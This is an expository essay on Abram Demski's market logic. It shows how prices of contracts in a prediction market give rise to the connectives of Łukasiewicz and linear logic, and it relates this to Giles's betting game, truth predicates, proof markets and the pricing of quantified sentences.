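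Ann again sets the prices and must take no risk herself. Suppose Alice has 70 cents and expects the price of a good G to rise, while Bob has 30 cents and expects it to fall. Ann sets the price at 70 cents and Alice buys one share. Bob sells one share *short*, meaning he sells a share he doesn't own and owes it to Ann. That share could later cost as much as a dollar, so Ann makes him keep a dollar as collateral. He has exactly enough, with 30 cents of his own and 70 from the sale. If the price falls to 50 cents, Bob can buy a share back and is 20 cents ahead, while Alice's share has lost 20 cents. Ann breaks even whether the price rises or falls.

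The two budgets determine the price. At price *p*, Alice can afford 0.7/*p* shares and Bob can cover 0.3/(1 − *p*), and these amounts are equal only at 70 cents. If Bob also had 70 cents, the price would be 50 cents.

Demski limits the total money in the market to one dollar, even though a new trader arrives with money every day. The *n*th newcomer brings only 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of a dollar, so all the newcomers together bring 50 cents. But they may also bring goods, and Demski sets no limit on those.

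### Implication as a trade that never loses

Suppose one certificate pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and the morning is cloudy. Anyone holding the second should be willing to swap it for the first, whatever their prices, because the first pays in every case where the second does. "Rain and a cloudy morning" also implies "rain". Demski treats the implication and the safe swap as the same thing, so G ⊢ H ("G implies H") means that swapping G for H can never lose money.

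Ann will always agree to such a swap if she is giving up G. She will hand over any good for a dollar, since no good can be worth more. The dollar therefore acts as "true", written ⊤, which every statement implies. A contract that never pays acts as "false", which implies every statement, and Ann will give it to anyone who asks.

Demski adds that Ann will accept money for nothing, and he writes this as ⊢ G, which normally means that G is a theorem. A commenter pointed out that accepting money for nothing should be written ⊢ ⊤, and that ⊢ G would mean accepting the good G for nothing. Even with this correction, every good would be a theorem, because Ann can safely accept any good for nothing. The notation works if the empty space on the left stands for a dollar, because ⊢ G then holds only for goods that are always worth a dollar.

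### Contracts that act as "not", "or" and "and"

Demski next considers contracts whose payoffs depend on the prices of goods. The holder can redeem a contract at any time. Like a good, a contract must always be worth between $0 and $1, so nobody can trade a contract that pays minus the price of G. The last column below assumes that G costs 70 cents and H costs 60 cents.

| Contract | What it pays | Payoff today |
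|---|---|---|
| ¬G | $1 minus the price of G | $0.30 |
| G ∨ H | The better of G and H | $0.70 |
| G ∧ H | The worse of G and H | $0.60 |
| G ⊕ H | The sum of the two prices, but at most $1 | $1.00 |
| G ⊗ H | The sum of the two prices minus $1, but at least $0 | $0.30 |

Bob's short sale of G is equivalent to holding its negation, ¬G. He put up 30 cents of his own, and his position is worth a dollar minus the price of G. If he sold ¬G short, his position would be worth a dollar minus the price of ¬G, which is the price of G. "Not not G" is therefore the same as G, but the two are different statements in the intuitionistic market of *Logical Share Splitting*.

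"Or" has two versions because there are two ways to keep a combination of G and H from exceeding a dollar. One pays the value of whichever good is worth more. The other adds the two prices and caps the sum at a dollar. Each version of "or" gives a version of "and" if we negate G and H, combine them, and negate the result. For example, G ⊗ H is a dollar minus the capped sum of ¬G and ¬H, which here is $1 − (30¢ + 40¢) = 30¢. With G at 70 cents, each pair of "or" and "and" keeps two classical laws and breaks two.

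| Classical law | With ∨ and ∧ | With ⊕ and ⊗ |
|---|---|---|
| "G or not-G" is worth $1 | Fails: $0.70 | Holds |
| "G and not-G" is worth $0 | Fails: $0.30 | Holds |
| "G or G" is worth the same as G | Holds | Fails: $1.00 |
| "G and G" is worth the same as G | Holds | Fails: $0.40 |

Demski writes that "G or not-G" is always worth more than 50 cents in the first version, but at a price of exactly 50 cents it is worth exactly 50 cents.

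The last line of the table shows that contraction fails. Someone who gives up G for G ⊗ G would lose 30 cents, so a single G cannot be used twice. Weakening still holds, because G ⊗ H never pays more than G alone.

Demski thought that his contracts closely resembled Łukasiewicz logic but had not checked all the details. The formulas match those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, with payoffs in place of degrees of truth. In Łukasiewicz logic, "if G then H" has the value 1 − G + H, capped at 1. The corresponding contract, ¬G ⊕ H, pays a full dollar exactly when G costs no more than H. If G costs 10 cents more than H, the contract for "if G then H" pays 90 cents and the contract for "if H then G" pays a full dollar.

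So Ann can use known results about the logic. Swapping one such contract for another never loses money if the corresponding "if … then" formula is valid, meaning that its value is always 1. According to the encyclopedia, testing validity is co-NP-complete in Łukasiewicz logic, as it is in classical logic, so Ann can't expect the change of logic to make her checks easier in the worst case.

DaemonicSigil, who wrote *Logical Share Splitting*, commented that the posts resembled the earlier rule for exchanging A and B for "A and B" and "A or B". That rule is safe here with either pair of connectives, because 70 + 60 cents equals both 60 + 70 and 30 + 100. DaemonicSigil also noted that shares in theorems, unlike these contracts, pay either a dollar or nothing, so there are no intermediate values to choose between.

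Demski writes that a trader can swap G for G ∨ H without risk. This is true for the trader, but Ann can lose money on the swap. If she gives Bob G ∨ H for his share of G, and H then rises to a dollar, Bob can redeem the contract for a share of H worth a dollar, while Ann is left with a share of G worth 70 cents. She can safely make only the opposite exchange, giving Bob G for G ∨ H. Bob would seldom want that, so no sensible trader would request most of the trades that Ann can always allow.

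### What the price range decides

Demski concedes that he imported some assumptions, including the range from $0 to $1, which he needed to guarantee that Ann could find suitable prices. This range determines much of the logic. No good can cost more than a dollar, so Bob's collateral is a dollar, which makes negation "a dollar minus G". The cap in G ⊕ H and the floor in G ⊗ H are also there only to keep payoffs within the range. Without it, only "the better of" and "the worse of" would stay the same.

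If prices could be any number, positive or negative, the natural "and" would add the prices, giving $1.30 in the example, and the natural "not" would reverse the sign, turning 70 cents into minus 70 cents. These are the operations of Abelian logic, which Robert Meyer and John Slaney developed. *From Games to Truth Functions* derives both Abelian logic and Łukasiewicz logic from one kind of betting game by changing the payoffs.

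A contract that pays the price of G times the price of H, or 42 cents, also stays between $0 and $1, so the range alone doesn't determine which contract to call "and". This product is another standard "and" for partly true statements. One argument against it is that the payout of the matching "if … then" contract can jump. That contract pays the price of H divided by the price of G when G costs more than H, and a dollar otherwise. When both prices are zero, it pays a dollar, but if G rises to one cent and H stays at zero, it pays nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Łukasiewicz logic is the only one in its family in which every connective, including "if … then", is continuous. That suits a market in which traders' orders may not jump. But Demski's rules also permit the product contract, so he gets Łukasiewicz's connectives partly by choosing which contracts to call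 "or" and "and".

### The right to wait

The payoffs above are what the holder would get today, but she may do better by waiting. Suppose the price of G will stay at 70 cents, and tomorrow the price of H will move from 60 cents to either a dollar or 20 cents, with equal chances. The average of H's possible prices tomorrow is still 60 cents.

| Contract | Redeemed today | Average if redeemed tomorrow | With the right to choose |
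|---|---|---|---|
| G ∨ H | $0.70 | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| G ∧ H | $0.60 | $0.45 | $0.60 |
| G ⊕ H | $1.00 | $0.95 | $1.00 |
| G ⊗ H | $0.30 | $0.35 | $0.35 |

A contract that pays the better of two goods, G and H, is worth more tomorrow because the holder gains if H rises and still has G if H falls. A contract that pays the worse of the two loses value if H falls and gains nothing if H rises, so the holder should redeem it at once. In general, if today's price of each good equals its expected later price, waiting can add value to G ∨ H and G ⊗ H but never to G ∧ H, G ⊕ H or ¬G. Demski remarks that contracts redeemable at will are best represented as choices, but his formulas leave out the value of choosing when to redeem.

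This matters most for excluded middle. Let G be the claim that some remote digit of π is even, and suppose it trades at 50 cents. By the formula, G ∨ ¬G pays 50 cents today. But if someone will eventually calculate the digit, the holder can wait until either G or ¬G trades at a dollar, so a patient trader would pay a dollar for the contract now. The contract can trade below a dollar, violating excluded middle, only if the price of G might stay away from both $0 and $1. Demski says he would like to work out when his market comes to treat a good classically, and this condition gives part of an answer.

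The connectives thus describe a contract's *payoff*, not its *price*. The mathematician Daniele Mundici worked out what conditions the prices must satisfy when everyone settles on the same date. His theorem, as *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021) restates it, extends de Finetti's Dutch book argument to events that can be partly true. Prices are safe from a Dutch book exactly when they extend to a *state*. A state assigns a price of $1 to a contract that always pays $1, and it prices G ⊕ H at the sum of the prices of G and H whenever their payoffs can never total more than $1.

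*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) expresses coherence more concretely, as a weighted average. One lists possible sets of values for the goods, gives each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and averages the payoffs. The third column of the table is such an average, with a weight of one half on each outcome. If G costs 70 cents and H costs 60, a coherent price for the better of them can be anything from 70 cents to a dollar. If Ann priced it at 65 cents, a bookmaker could buy it from her, sell her a share of G for 70 cents and keep the 5-cent difference. So Łukasiewicz logic limits the price of a compound contract but doesn't determine it from the prices of its parts.

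### Which payoffs the connectives can reach

Demski believed that his connectives could approximate any contract of the kind he considered, but he couldn't find a reference. The natural place to look is Robert McNaughton's 1951 theorem that formulas of Łukasiewicz logic can express exactly those payoffs that are continuous, stay between 0 and 1, and are piecewise linear with integer coefficients. Every formula gives such a payoff because subtracting from 1, adding, capping, and taking the larger or smaller of two such functions never introduce a fractional coefficient or a jump. It is harder to prove that every such function has a formula.

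The connectives alone therefore cannot express a contract that always pays 50 cents, or even approximate it closely. When G costs nothing, a straight piece with whole-number coefficients gives a whole number of dollars, so every formula in G pays either $0 or $1 and misses by 50 cents.

But Demski's traders can also buy fractions of a contract, and half of a dollar contract pays 50 cents. *Rational Łukasiewicz logic and DMV-algebras* (2012) describes a version of the logic with fractional coefficients for similar reasons. Aguzzoli and Mundici show in *Weierstrass Approximation Theorem and Łukasiewicz Formulas with one Quantified Variable* that adding one quantified variable to the formulas also gives fractional coefficients, and that the resulting formulas approximate every continuous function to within any chosen error.

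For example, a trader who wants a contract that pays the square of G's price can approximate it by combining half a share of G with the contract G ⊗ 50¢, which pays whatever G costs above 50 cents. At a price of 70 cents, the combination pays 35 + 20 = 55 cents, while the square is 49 cents. The error is never more than 6.25 cents, and approximating the square with four straight segments instead of two reduces the maximum to about 1.6 cents. The theory of coherent prices also extends to fractional contracts. *Lukasiewicz logic and Riesz spaces* (2013) proves a version of de Finetti's criterion for a logic in which one can multiply a formula by any number between 0 and 1.

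So Demski's guess is right for continuous payoffs that depend on finitely many prices. It fails for payoffs that jump, including one of his own examples, a contract that pays a dollar if G costs at least 7 cents on day 4 and nothing otherwise. A formula can rise from $0 at 6 cents to $1 at 7 cents, but it then pays 90 cents at a price of 6.9 cents, where the contract pays nothing. A steeper formula narrows the range of prices where the two differ, but no continuous payoff can keep the error below 50 cents at every price near the threshold.

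### Giles's game

Demski asked readers whether anyone had discussed something similar before. The mathematical physicist Robin Giles had done so about fifty years earlier. According to Fermüller (2022), Giles published a betting game in 1974 as part of a logic for physics, and later used it to give a "tangible meaning" to reasoning with fuzzy sets. Fermüller and Metcalfe set out the game's rules precisely in *Giles's Game and the Proof Theory of Łukasiewicz Logic*.

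Two players make statements, and each pays the other one euro for each false statement they make. A simple statement predicts that an experiment will give a positive result. The result may vary, but the chance of success is fixed, and the players repeat the experiment for every assertion. Suppose Clara asserts P once and Ben asserts Q twice. If P and Q each have a 50 per cent chance of success, Ben expects to pay one euro and receive 50 cents. If P has a 20 per cent chance and Q has a 70 per cent chance, he expects to pay 60 cents and receive 80. Ben wins if he doesn't expect to lose money, regardless of what he actually pays.

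When Ben asserts "if G then H", Clara may attack by asserting G, and Ben must then assert H. She may also let the statement go, and then nobody pays. Suppose G succeeds 70 per cent of the time and H 60 per cent. If Clara attacks, Ben expects to pay 40 cents on H and receive 30 on G, so he loses 10 cents on average. The value of "if G then H" in Łukasiewicz logic is 0.9, which is 1 minus this loss in dollars. For "if H then G", an attack would earn Ben 10 cents on average, so Clara lets the statement go and its value is 1.

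The other connectives work the same way. If Ben asserts "G or not-G" and may choose which side to defend, he picks G and expects to lose 30 cents, so the statement's value is 0.7. If he has to assert G twice, he expects to lose 60 cents, so the value of G ⊗ G is 0.4. Contraction fails here because a second assertion requires a second experiment, which may also fail. In Demski's market, two shares of G are just two copies of the same share, so he can only define G ⊗ G by a formula.

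Giles showed that Ben can win with a formula, whatever the chances of the experiments, exactly when the formula is valid in Łukasiewicz logic. His notion of consequence is close to Demski's. A review of *Giles's game and the proof theory of Łukasiewicz logic* explains that a sentence follows from others if anyone who accepts bets on the others can also bet on it "without fear of loss". But Giles means expected loss. If both players assert G, Ben may still have to pay a euro because his experiment failed and Clara's succeeded. In Demski's market, a share bought and a share sold cancel exactly.

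### Sentences about their own truth

*Infinitesimally False*, which Demski wrote with a co-author, also uses Łukasiewicz logic, but to let a language express the truth of its own sentences. Tarski had shown that this is impossible in classical logic, under fairly mild assumptions, because of the Liar, "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. If truth has degrees, the Liar's value must equal 1 minus itself, so it is 1/2. A stronger version adds the sentence's value to itself, caps the sum at 1, and then negates it, which gives a value of 1/3.

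Brouwer's theorem, which guaranteed that Ann's prices existed in the 2016 market, also guarantees that suitable values exist for any finite collection of such sentences. Demski's market relies on Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's. A commenter noted that the sentence "my truth value is exactly 0" is still paradoxical. The reply was that the logic can handle only continuous functions of truth, which is a real compromise but an acceptable one.

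Infinite collections cause more serious trouble. In *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* (1995), Greg Restall proved that adding a truth predicate to arithmetic in this logic makes the theory *omega-inconsistent*. Roughly, the theory proves a general claim for each number separately, and also proves that the claim has an exception. The trouble comes from a sentence that amounts to "for some number *n*, joining *n* copies of this sentence with ⊗ gives something false". If the sentence has the value 1, joining any number of copies also gives 1, so its value should be 0. If it has the value 0.99, joining a hundred copies gives 0, so its value should be 1.

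*Infinitesimally False* proposes values infinitely close to 1 and quantifiers that cover only a fixed, infinitely large number of cases. The post leaves open whether the result contains its own notion of truth or only a series of theories, each able to describe the truth of smaller ones. Its practical motive is a worry that, if no theory of meaning can cover itself, people may be able to interpret only AI systems less capable than they are.

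The sequel *Market Truth* replaces the infinitely large number with the day of the market. On day 99, the sentence covers only up to 99 copies. If the sentence's price is 99 cents, 99 copies joined together are worth one cent, so the claim that one of the joined sentences is false is worth 99 cents, which matches the sentence's own price. On day *n* the price is *n*/(*n* + 1) of a dollar. But as the days pass, the price of any fixed number of copies joined together also approaches a dollar. In the limit, every joined sentence costs a dollar and so does the claim that one of them is false, which is Restall's problem again. So although the prices are consistent each day, their limits are not a satisfactory account of truth.

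*Market Truth* also considers defining the truth of a statement as the price it eventually reaches. Demski doubts this definition, since even unlimited deliberation could end in a mistake. The definition would also give a truth value to every good with a limit price, including nonsense.

### Prices as degrees of vagueness

Demski tentatively suggests that a good whose price stays at 70 cents forever could represent a vague statement. "That box is small" may be true to degree 0.7 even after everyone has measured the box. On this reading, "if box A is small, box B is small" is fully true when B is at least as small as A. "The box is small and it is not small" has the value 0.3 with ∧, which is tolerable for a borderline box. The same value would be absurd for "the digit is even and it is not even" when a digit of π is probably even, because the digit can't be partly both. A price of 70 cents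 can therefore express either ignorance or vagueness, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

Łukasiewicz logic also assumes that all degrees of truth are comparable. This is reasonable when comparing how small two boxes are, but it also implies that at least one of "if the box is small, the soup is hot" and "if the soup is hot, the box is small" must be completely true, which few people would accept.

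In *Informality*, Demski separates vagueness from ambiguity. An ambiguous word has several possible meanings, so a reader doesn't know which inferences apply, while a vague word may have only one meaning but no sharp boundary. He hopes to identify meanings from trades between strings of symbols. If traders regularly swap "this is an apple" for "this is a fruit", and "this is not a fruit" for "this is not an apple", the pattern suggests that "apple" is narrower than "fruit". A commenter objected that vague sentences change meaning with context and can become precise, and that degrees of truth miss this important part of vagueness. This seems right for "small", which means different things for a box and a house, so no single price for "that is small" can record the difference.

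Fermüller (2009), in *Revisiting Giles's game*, argues that Giles's approach and supervaluationism can share a framework. Supervaluationism treats a vague sentence as true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. In Giles's terms, the experiment for "the box is small" could be to pick one of these ways at random and check whether the sentence is true under it. A degree of 0.7 would then be an ordinary probability.

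The economist Evan Piermont has since applied degrees of truth to actual contracts. *Vague Preferences and Contracts* (Piermont 2026) models a person who values acts that depend on statements in a language, some only partly true, and shows how to infer from her choices the degrees of truth she assigns to the statements. When two parties must write their contract in such statements, vagueness can distort the outcome, but under mild conditions the distortion disappears as the cost of writing more complicated contracts falls to zero.

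## Linear logic and proof search as a model of the market

Contraction fails in Demski's market because two units of a good can be worth more than one. Jean-Yves Girard built *linear logic* around this difference in 1987. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) describes the logic's formulas as resources. Each premise stands for one unit, which a proof must use exactly once. Demski and others suspect that a market would follow a logic like this if nobody imposed another, but their proposals are conjectures.

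nLab's *linear logic*, an online reference page, explains the idea with cake. Anyone who has a slice of cake can eat it, so someone with two slices can keep one and eat the other. Contraction would merge the two identical premises into one, and a single slice would then be enough both to keep and to eat. Linear logic forbids that step.

### Owning, choosing and owing

Suppose a café sells a coffee for 30 cents and a slice of cake for 40. Linear logic can combine them in several ways. The prices below are not part of the logic, but they are natural if customers use what they buy immediately.

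| Formula | What the holder has | Price |
|---|---|---|
| coffee ⊗ cake | One of each | $0.70 |
| coffee & cake | One of the two, and the holder chooses | $0.40 |
| coffee ⊕ cake | One of the two, and the café chooses | $0.30 |
| coffee ⊸ cake | A voucher that turns a coffee into a cake | $0.10 |

Demski used the symbol ⊕ for a capped sum, which is a different operation from Girard's ⊕. The negation of "coffee" is a debt of one coffee. A fifth connective, ⅋, ties a debt to a good, so the voucher is the same as (debt of a coffee) ⅋ cake. The formula "!coffee" stands for a machine that makes as many coffees as the holder wants, including none.

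Linear logic has two versions of "and" because spending a resource uses it up. Ben's 40 cents will buy either coffee or cake, whichever he prefers, so he can get coffee & cake. He can't get coffee ⊗ cake, which means both items, unless he can spend the same 40 cents twice. According to nLab, the two versions become equivalent once contraction and weakening apply to everything, and the result is classical logic.

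### Copying a share and throwing one away

Clara owns one share of φ, which trades at 60 cents. If the market allowed contraction, she could turn it into two shares, sell one and repeat, making unlimited money without knowing anything about φ. But if Clara knows a proof of φ, she can use φ as a fact in ten other proofs without proving it again.

Weakening is harmless by comparison. If Clara throws her share away, she loses 60 cents and Ann loses nothing. Economists call this free disposal. Linear logic with weakening is called *affine logic*. Demski's market is closer to affine logic than to linear logic because it allows weakening. In *Market Logic II*, someone who swaps G ⊗ H for G can never lose money.

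Clara can't ignore a share that she owes, but in Demski's market she can discard it along with its dollar of collateral, because together they are never worth less than zero. Weakening therefore depends on the collateral. If prices could be negative, as in Abelian logic, some goods would be burdens and weakening would fail.

### Where Łukasiewicz logic fits

Demski's own contracts led him to Łukasiewicz logic, which lies between affine and classical logic. Arthan and Oliva (2014), in *On Affine Logic and Łukasiewicz Logic*, worked out how much contraction it contains. They obtain it from affine logic by adding one axiom:

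A ⊗ (A ⊸ B) ⊢ B ⊗ (B ⊸ A).

In the café, this would let someone exchange a coffee and a coffee-to-cake voucher for a cake and a cake-to-coffee voucher. Affine logic doesn't permit that, because using the first voucher yields only a cake. But the exchange is fair if only prices matter. The coffee and its voucher cost 30 + 10 = 40 cents. The cake also costs 40 cents, and the return voucher is worthless because a cake is worth more than a coffee. In the other direction, the axiom lets people make change by splitting a 40-cent cake into a 30-cent coffee and a 10-cent voucher.

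| Logic | Discard a good | Make change | Copy a good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | No | No |
| Affine | Yes | No | No |
| Łukasiewicz | Yes | Yes | No |
| Classical | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Arthan and Oliva show that contraction implies their axiom, but not the reverse. They measure truth on a reversed scale, with 0 for true and 1 for false. On that scale, ⊗ adds values, up to a limit of 1, as the café adds the prices of a coffee and a cake. Subtracted from a dollar, the prices of Demski's two goods change from 70 and 60 cents to 30 and 40 cents, and the price of his G ⊗ H changes from 30 cents to 70, which is the sum of 30 and 40.

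### Auctions and swaps as proofs

Linear logic already has uses in allocating goods. *Modelling Combinatorial Auctions in Linear Logic* (Porello and Endriss, 2010) translates auctions for bundles of goods into linear logic. Suppose a bidder offers $1 for two coffees and $3 for a coffee with a cake. Two coffees and a cake raise only $3, because each coffee can count towards only one offer. Adding a third coffee brings the total to $4.

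Porello and Endriss prove that an auctioneer can raise *k* dollars if and only if linear logic, with free disposal, proves "*k* dollars" from the goods, the bids and a rule that each item goes to at most one bidder. The proof also gives the allocation of items. Finding a proof can be slow, since the problem is NP-complete for formulas with only ⊗ and ⊸, and probably harder with & and ⊕. They don't recommend running auctions this way, and their theorem concerns a single sale, with no prices that improve over time.

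Some exchanges need more than linear logic. In *Policies for Fair Exchanges of Resources*, Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues (2024) describe three card players. Alice will give a spell book for a heavy weapon, Bob a light weapon for a spell book, and Carl a heavy weapon for a light one. A three-way swap satisfies them all, but if each promise is an ordinary linear implication (⊸), everyone waits to receive a card before giving one. Ceragioli and colleagues add a new kind of implication for circular promises and prove that the standard computational fragment of linear logic can't express it.

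Ann's market has no such deadlock because all orders go through her and settle together. A logic of the whole market would therefore have to describe what she does as well as the trades each person could make alone.

### Demski's conjecture about contracts

Demski argued for something like linear logic in a recorded discussion of where the events in probability theory come from. The standard theory assumes a collection of events, called a sigma-algebra, that is closed under "and", "or" and "not", and he wanted to derive that collection instead.

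He reasoned that if beliefs are the prices of tradable goods, then the natural ways to combine beliefs are the ways to combine contracts. A promise of one A and one B behaves like A ⊗ B, and a short sale of A behaves like the negation of A. He thought the other connectives would also match natural kinds of contract.

Demski called this conjecture very speculative. He had no fully satisfying account of why the result should be linear logic, and he felt that something was deeply wrong with linear logic too.

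The contracts in *Market Logic II* count against the strict version of Demski's conjecture. Their payoffs depend only on prices between $0 and $1, so making change is always fair and the result is Łukasiewicz logic. To get linear or affine logic, he would have to track which goods can turn into which others, even when their prices are equal.

### A proof as a chain of trades

In a forum comment, John Wentworth sketched a market that does keep track of such conversions. He was responding to a post in which Demski noted, as DaemonicSigil did, that a proof earns little once the price is close to a dollar.

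Wentworth's market reverses the prices, so a contract on a true statement is worth $0 and a contract on a false one is worth $1. Anyone can create or destroy contracts on axioms for free, and can convert a contract into an equivalent contract one logical step at a time. A trader who knows a proof can therefore make contracts on the theorem for free and sell them as long as their price stays above zero.

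His comment gives no worked example, but a short proof might go like this. Suppose A and "if A then B" are axioms, and a contract on B costs 20 cents, which corresponds to an 80 per cent belief in B. Eve has noticed that B follows from the axioms.

1. She creates a contract on A for free.
2. She creates a contract on "if A then B" for free.
3. She exchanges the two for one contract on "A, and if A then B".
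4. She converts this into a contract on B.
5. She sells it for 20 cents.

Step 4 goes beyond Wentworth's description because it replaces a sentence with B, which is weaker rather than equivalent. The market can still allow the step without risk because it never gives out more than it takes in.

| A | B | The contracts Eve hands in pay | The contract on B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $0 | $0 |
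| True | False | $1 | $1 |
| False | True | $1 | $0 |
| False | False | $1 | $1 |

As Eve repeats the chain, her sales push the price of B towards zero, which in this market means certainty. The operator sees her proof in the conversions, but other traders see only the price. Wentworth hoped that such a market could work without the deductive process, because anyone with a proof could supply true contracts. Several markets could run separately, and traders who buy in one and sell in another would keep prices nearly equal.

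Suppose Dan buys a contract on an unproved statement C for 30 cents, and he can prove both D and E from C. He can convert his contract into one on D or one on E, but to get both he must buy a second contract on C. He can also convert it into a single contract on the sentence "D and E", but that contract pays at most a dollar, so it is different from owning separate contracts on D and E.

If C were an axiom, Dan could create the second copy for free. Wentworth saw a resemblance to linear logic but doubted that his market was equivalent to it, because truth is free in the market. He described his grasp of linear logic as very hand-wavy. Demski replied that he still suspected an equivalence but hadn't made it work. Linear logic can represent free axioms by marking them with "!", so free truth alone doesn't rule out an equivalence. The equivalence remains a conjecture, and Wentworth's sketch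 includes no proof that suitable prices exist.

### Traders and market maker as two phases

A program searching for a proof often works backwards from its goal, replacing it with simpler goals. Some replacements are always safe, while others involve a choice that the program may have to undo.

Suppose Ben runs the café and must supply coffee & cake. The customer will choose, so Ben only has to check that he could make either one. If he must supply coffee ⊕ cake, he chooses, and he may choose the one he has no ingredients for. If he must supply coffee ⊗ cake, he has to decide how to divide his ingredients between them. *Wider systems for linear logic with fixed points* (2026) calls connectives *negative* if their rules are always safe to apply, as with & and ⅋, and calls the others, such as ⊗ and ⊕, *positive*. A connective's *polarity* is whether it is negative or positive.

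Jean-Marc Andreoli used the distinction to shorten the search. According to *Structural focalization* (2011), his key observation was that a program only needs to consider proofs that alternate between two phases. In one phase it applies all the safe rules, in any order, and in the other it picks a formula and makes the risky choices.

The note *Logical Inductors as Proof Search* compares the traders to a phase of parallel deductions, and the market maker to a phase that settles everything jointly by finding fair prices. It conjectures that some generalisation of logical induction amounts to proof search in a substructural logic. It suggests that this could lead to an efficient implementation but gives no algorithm.

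The comparison fits the daily routine of the 2016 market fairly well. The traders can write their orders independently, and then Ann tries one price list after another until one passes. But Andreoli's search stops when it proves its goal, whereas Ann continues forever and has no single statement to prove. The resemblance is only an analogy, because the note doesn't specify which formula a price list would prove or which rule of logic a trade would follow.

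The note also suggests having traders handle logical uncertainty and the market maker handle empirical uncertainty. The market maker would do this by turning observed properties of the market into logical propositions. For example, it might turn the observation that φ costs 60 cents today into a proposition for traders to reason about.

Uncertainty may not divide this way. Ann's program determines her future prices, so in the 2016 market uncertainty about them is logical, even though they look like something a trader must wait to observe. A trader can also have an opinion about an unseen coin as easily as about a digit of π. Other proposals price observations and mathematics together without relying on this division.

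The note ends with three open questions:

- What are the most general forms of a trader, a market and a market maker?
- What kind of belief is most natural for each of them?
- What can we prove about knowledge that the market holds but no efficient trader could encode, and what logic does that knowledge follow?

The last question already makes sense for Ann's market. Ben would have bought φ below 80 cents and Clara below 30, but their orders produced a price of 60 cents, which neither had proposed.

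### What a theorem would need

Proving any of these conjectures would first require a definition of exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in worlds where every sentence is true or false, but this doesn't work for goods such as a coffee, which are neither. The auction theorem suggests instead counting a trader's goods as worth at least *k* dollars if the logic proves "*k* dollars" from them. The definition would also need an upper value, for goods that might later turn out to be worth more.

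Existing work on probability covers only neighbouring cases. *Encoding de Finetti's coherence within Łukasiewicz logic and MV-algebras* (2023) expresses the coherence of betting odds inside Łukasiewicz logic. According to *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*, Paris extended the Dutch book theorem to several modal logics and to some logics that tolerate contradictions. *Categorical Proof Theory of Co-Intuitionistic Linear Logic* (2014) comes closer. It gives a probabilistic reading, with formulas as events, of a small fragment of linear logic that has only ⅋ and a form of subtraction, but it doesn't give a betting theorem for the whole of linear logic.

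Proving that prices exist looks easier. Brouwer's theorem needs continuous orders and a fixed price range, but it does not depend on what the goods mean. Ann would also need a mechanical way to check that her approximate prices were good enough. The trick Max used to reproduce a given set of prices comes from Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*. Wentworth expects it to work for other definitions of exploitation, though it would still have to start from prices that nobody can exploit.

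Convergence would probably carry over too. A trader can repeatedly buy a good at 40 cents and sell it at 60 without knowing what it is, as long as her purchase and sale cancel, just as handing over a coffee settles a debt of one coffee.

The classical case is harder to recover. *Hoops, Coops and the Algebraic Semantics of Continuous Logic* (2012) points out that copying is valid in Łukasiewicz logic only when every value is 0 or 1. A sentence that someone eventually proves or refutes reaches one of those values, but an independent sentence may cost 60 cents forever. Even then, "φ and φ" costs the same as φ in Ann's original market, although two shares of φ cost twice as much as one. A theorem that recovered her prices would therefore have to let traders copy and discard sentences but not copy shares.

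## Betting on quantified sentences through a two-player game

Most mathematical claims contain the words "for every" or "there is". In Ann's original market, a sentence that begins "there is a number" is a single unit, and she learns about it only from what the deductive process proves. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh wanted to price such sentences without relying on proofs. In their market, the buyer and seller of a share play a game in which they take turns naming numbers, and the winner collects the dollar. They state as their main theorem that the prices of a large class of true sentences tend to $1. As stated, this can't hold for any prices that a program can calculate, but the game still gives a share in a quantified sentence a clear meaning.

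### Claims that no finite observation settles

"This program halts" is a *verifiable* claim. If it is true, anyone who runs the program for long enough will see it halt, but no amount of waiting can show it is false. Goldbach's conjecture is *falsifiable*, because a single even number could refute it but no finite list of even numbers can establish it.

Bets on both kinds of claim are easy to settle. A share in a verifiable claim pays a dollar when someone verifies the claim. A share in a falsifiable claim pays a dollar at once, and the holder must give the dollar back if someone refutes the claim. If Ben buys a share in Goldbach's conjecture for 98 cents, he gets a dollar and is 2 cents ahead. If a counterexample turns up, he returns the dollar and has lost 98 cents.

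"There are infinitely many primes" is neither verifiable nor falsifiable in this sense, because a list of a billion primes doesn't prove it and a long stretch of numbers without a prime doesn't refute it. Ann's original market can still pay on it, because Euclid proved it.

Logicians classify such claims by the *arithmetical hierarchy*. They write a sentence with all its quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") at the front, followed by a condition that a program can check, and count how many times the two kinds alternate.

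| Form | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| There is an *x* … | Σ₁ | This program halts |
| For every *x* … | Π₁ | Goldbach's conjecture |
| There is an *x* such that for every *y* … | Σ₂ | Some row of an infinite grid is entirely black |
| For every *x* there is a *y* … | Π₂ | There are infinitely many primes |

Negating a sentence swaps the two quantifiers, so the negation of a Σ₂ sentence is a Π₂ sentence. Claims about limits often need a third quantifier. "The proportion of heads approaches one half" means that for every margin there is a toss such that, for every later toss, the proportion is within that margin of one half. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope that markets could eventually price statistical claims like this.

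### Why larger windows fail

One natural way to pay on the grid in the third line of the table is to use a larger part of it every day. On day *n*, the payment depends on the first *n* rows and columns. If one of these rows is black across all *n* columns, the holder has a dollar that day, and otherwise the holder gives it back.

This rule fails for the sentence "some *x* is at least as large as every *y*". Suppose we colour the square in row *x* and column *y* black if *x* is at least *y*, so that row 1 starts with one black square, row 2 with two, and so on. On each day *n*, row *n* is black across the whole window, so the sentence is true within the window and the holder keeps the dollar. But the sentence is false, because each row *n* turns white at column *n* + 1, so no row is entirely black.

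A wider window doesn't help. If the window covers *n* rows and *n*² columns on day *n*, the first *n*² squares of row *n* can be black and the rest white. The same construction works against any schedule of growing windows fixed in advance.

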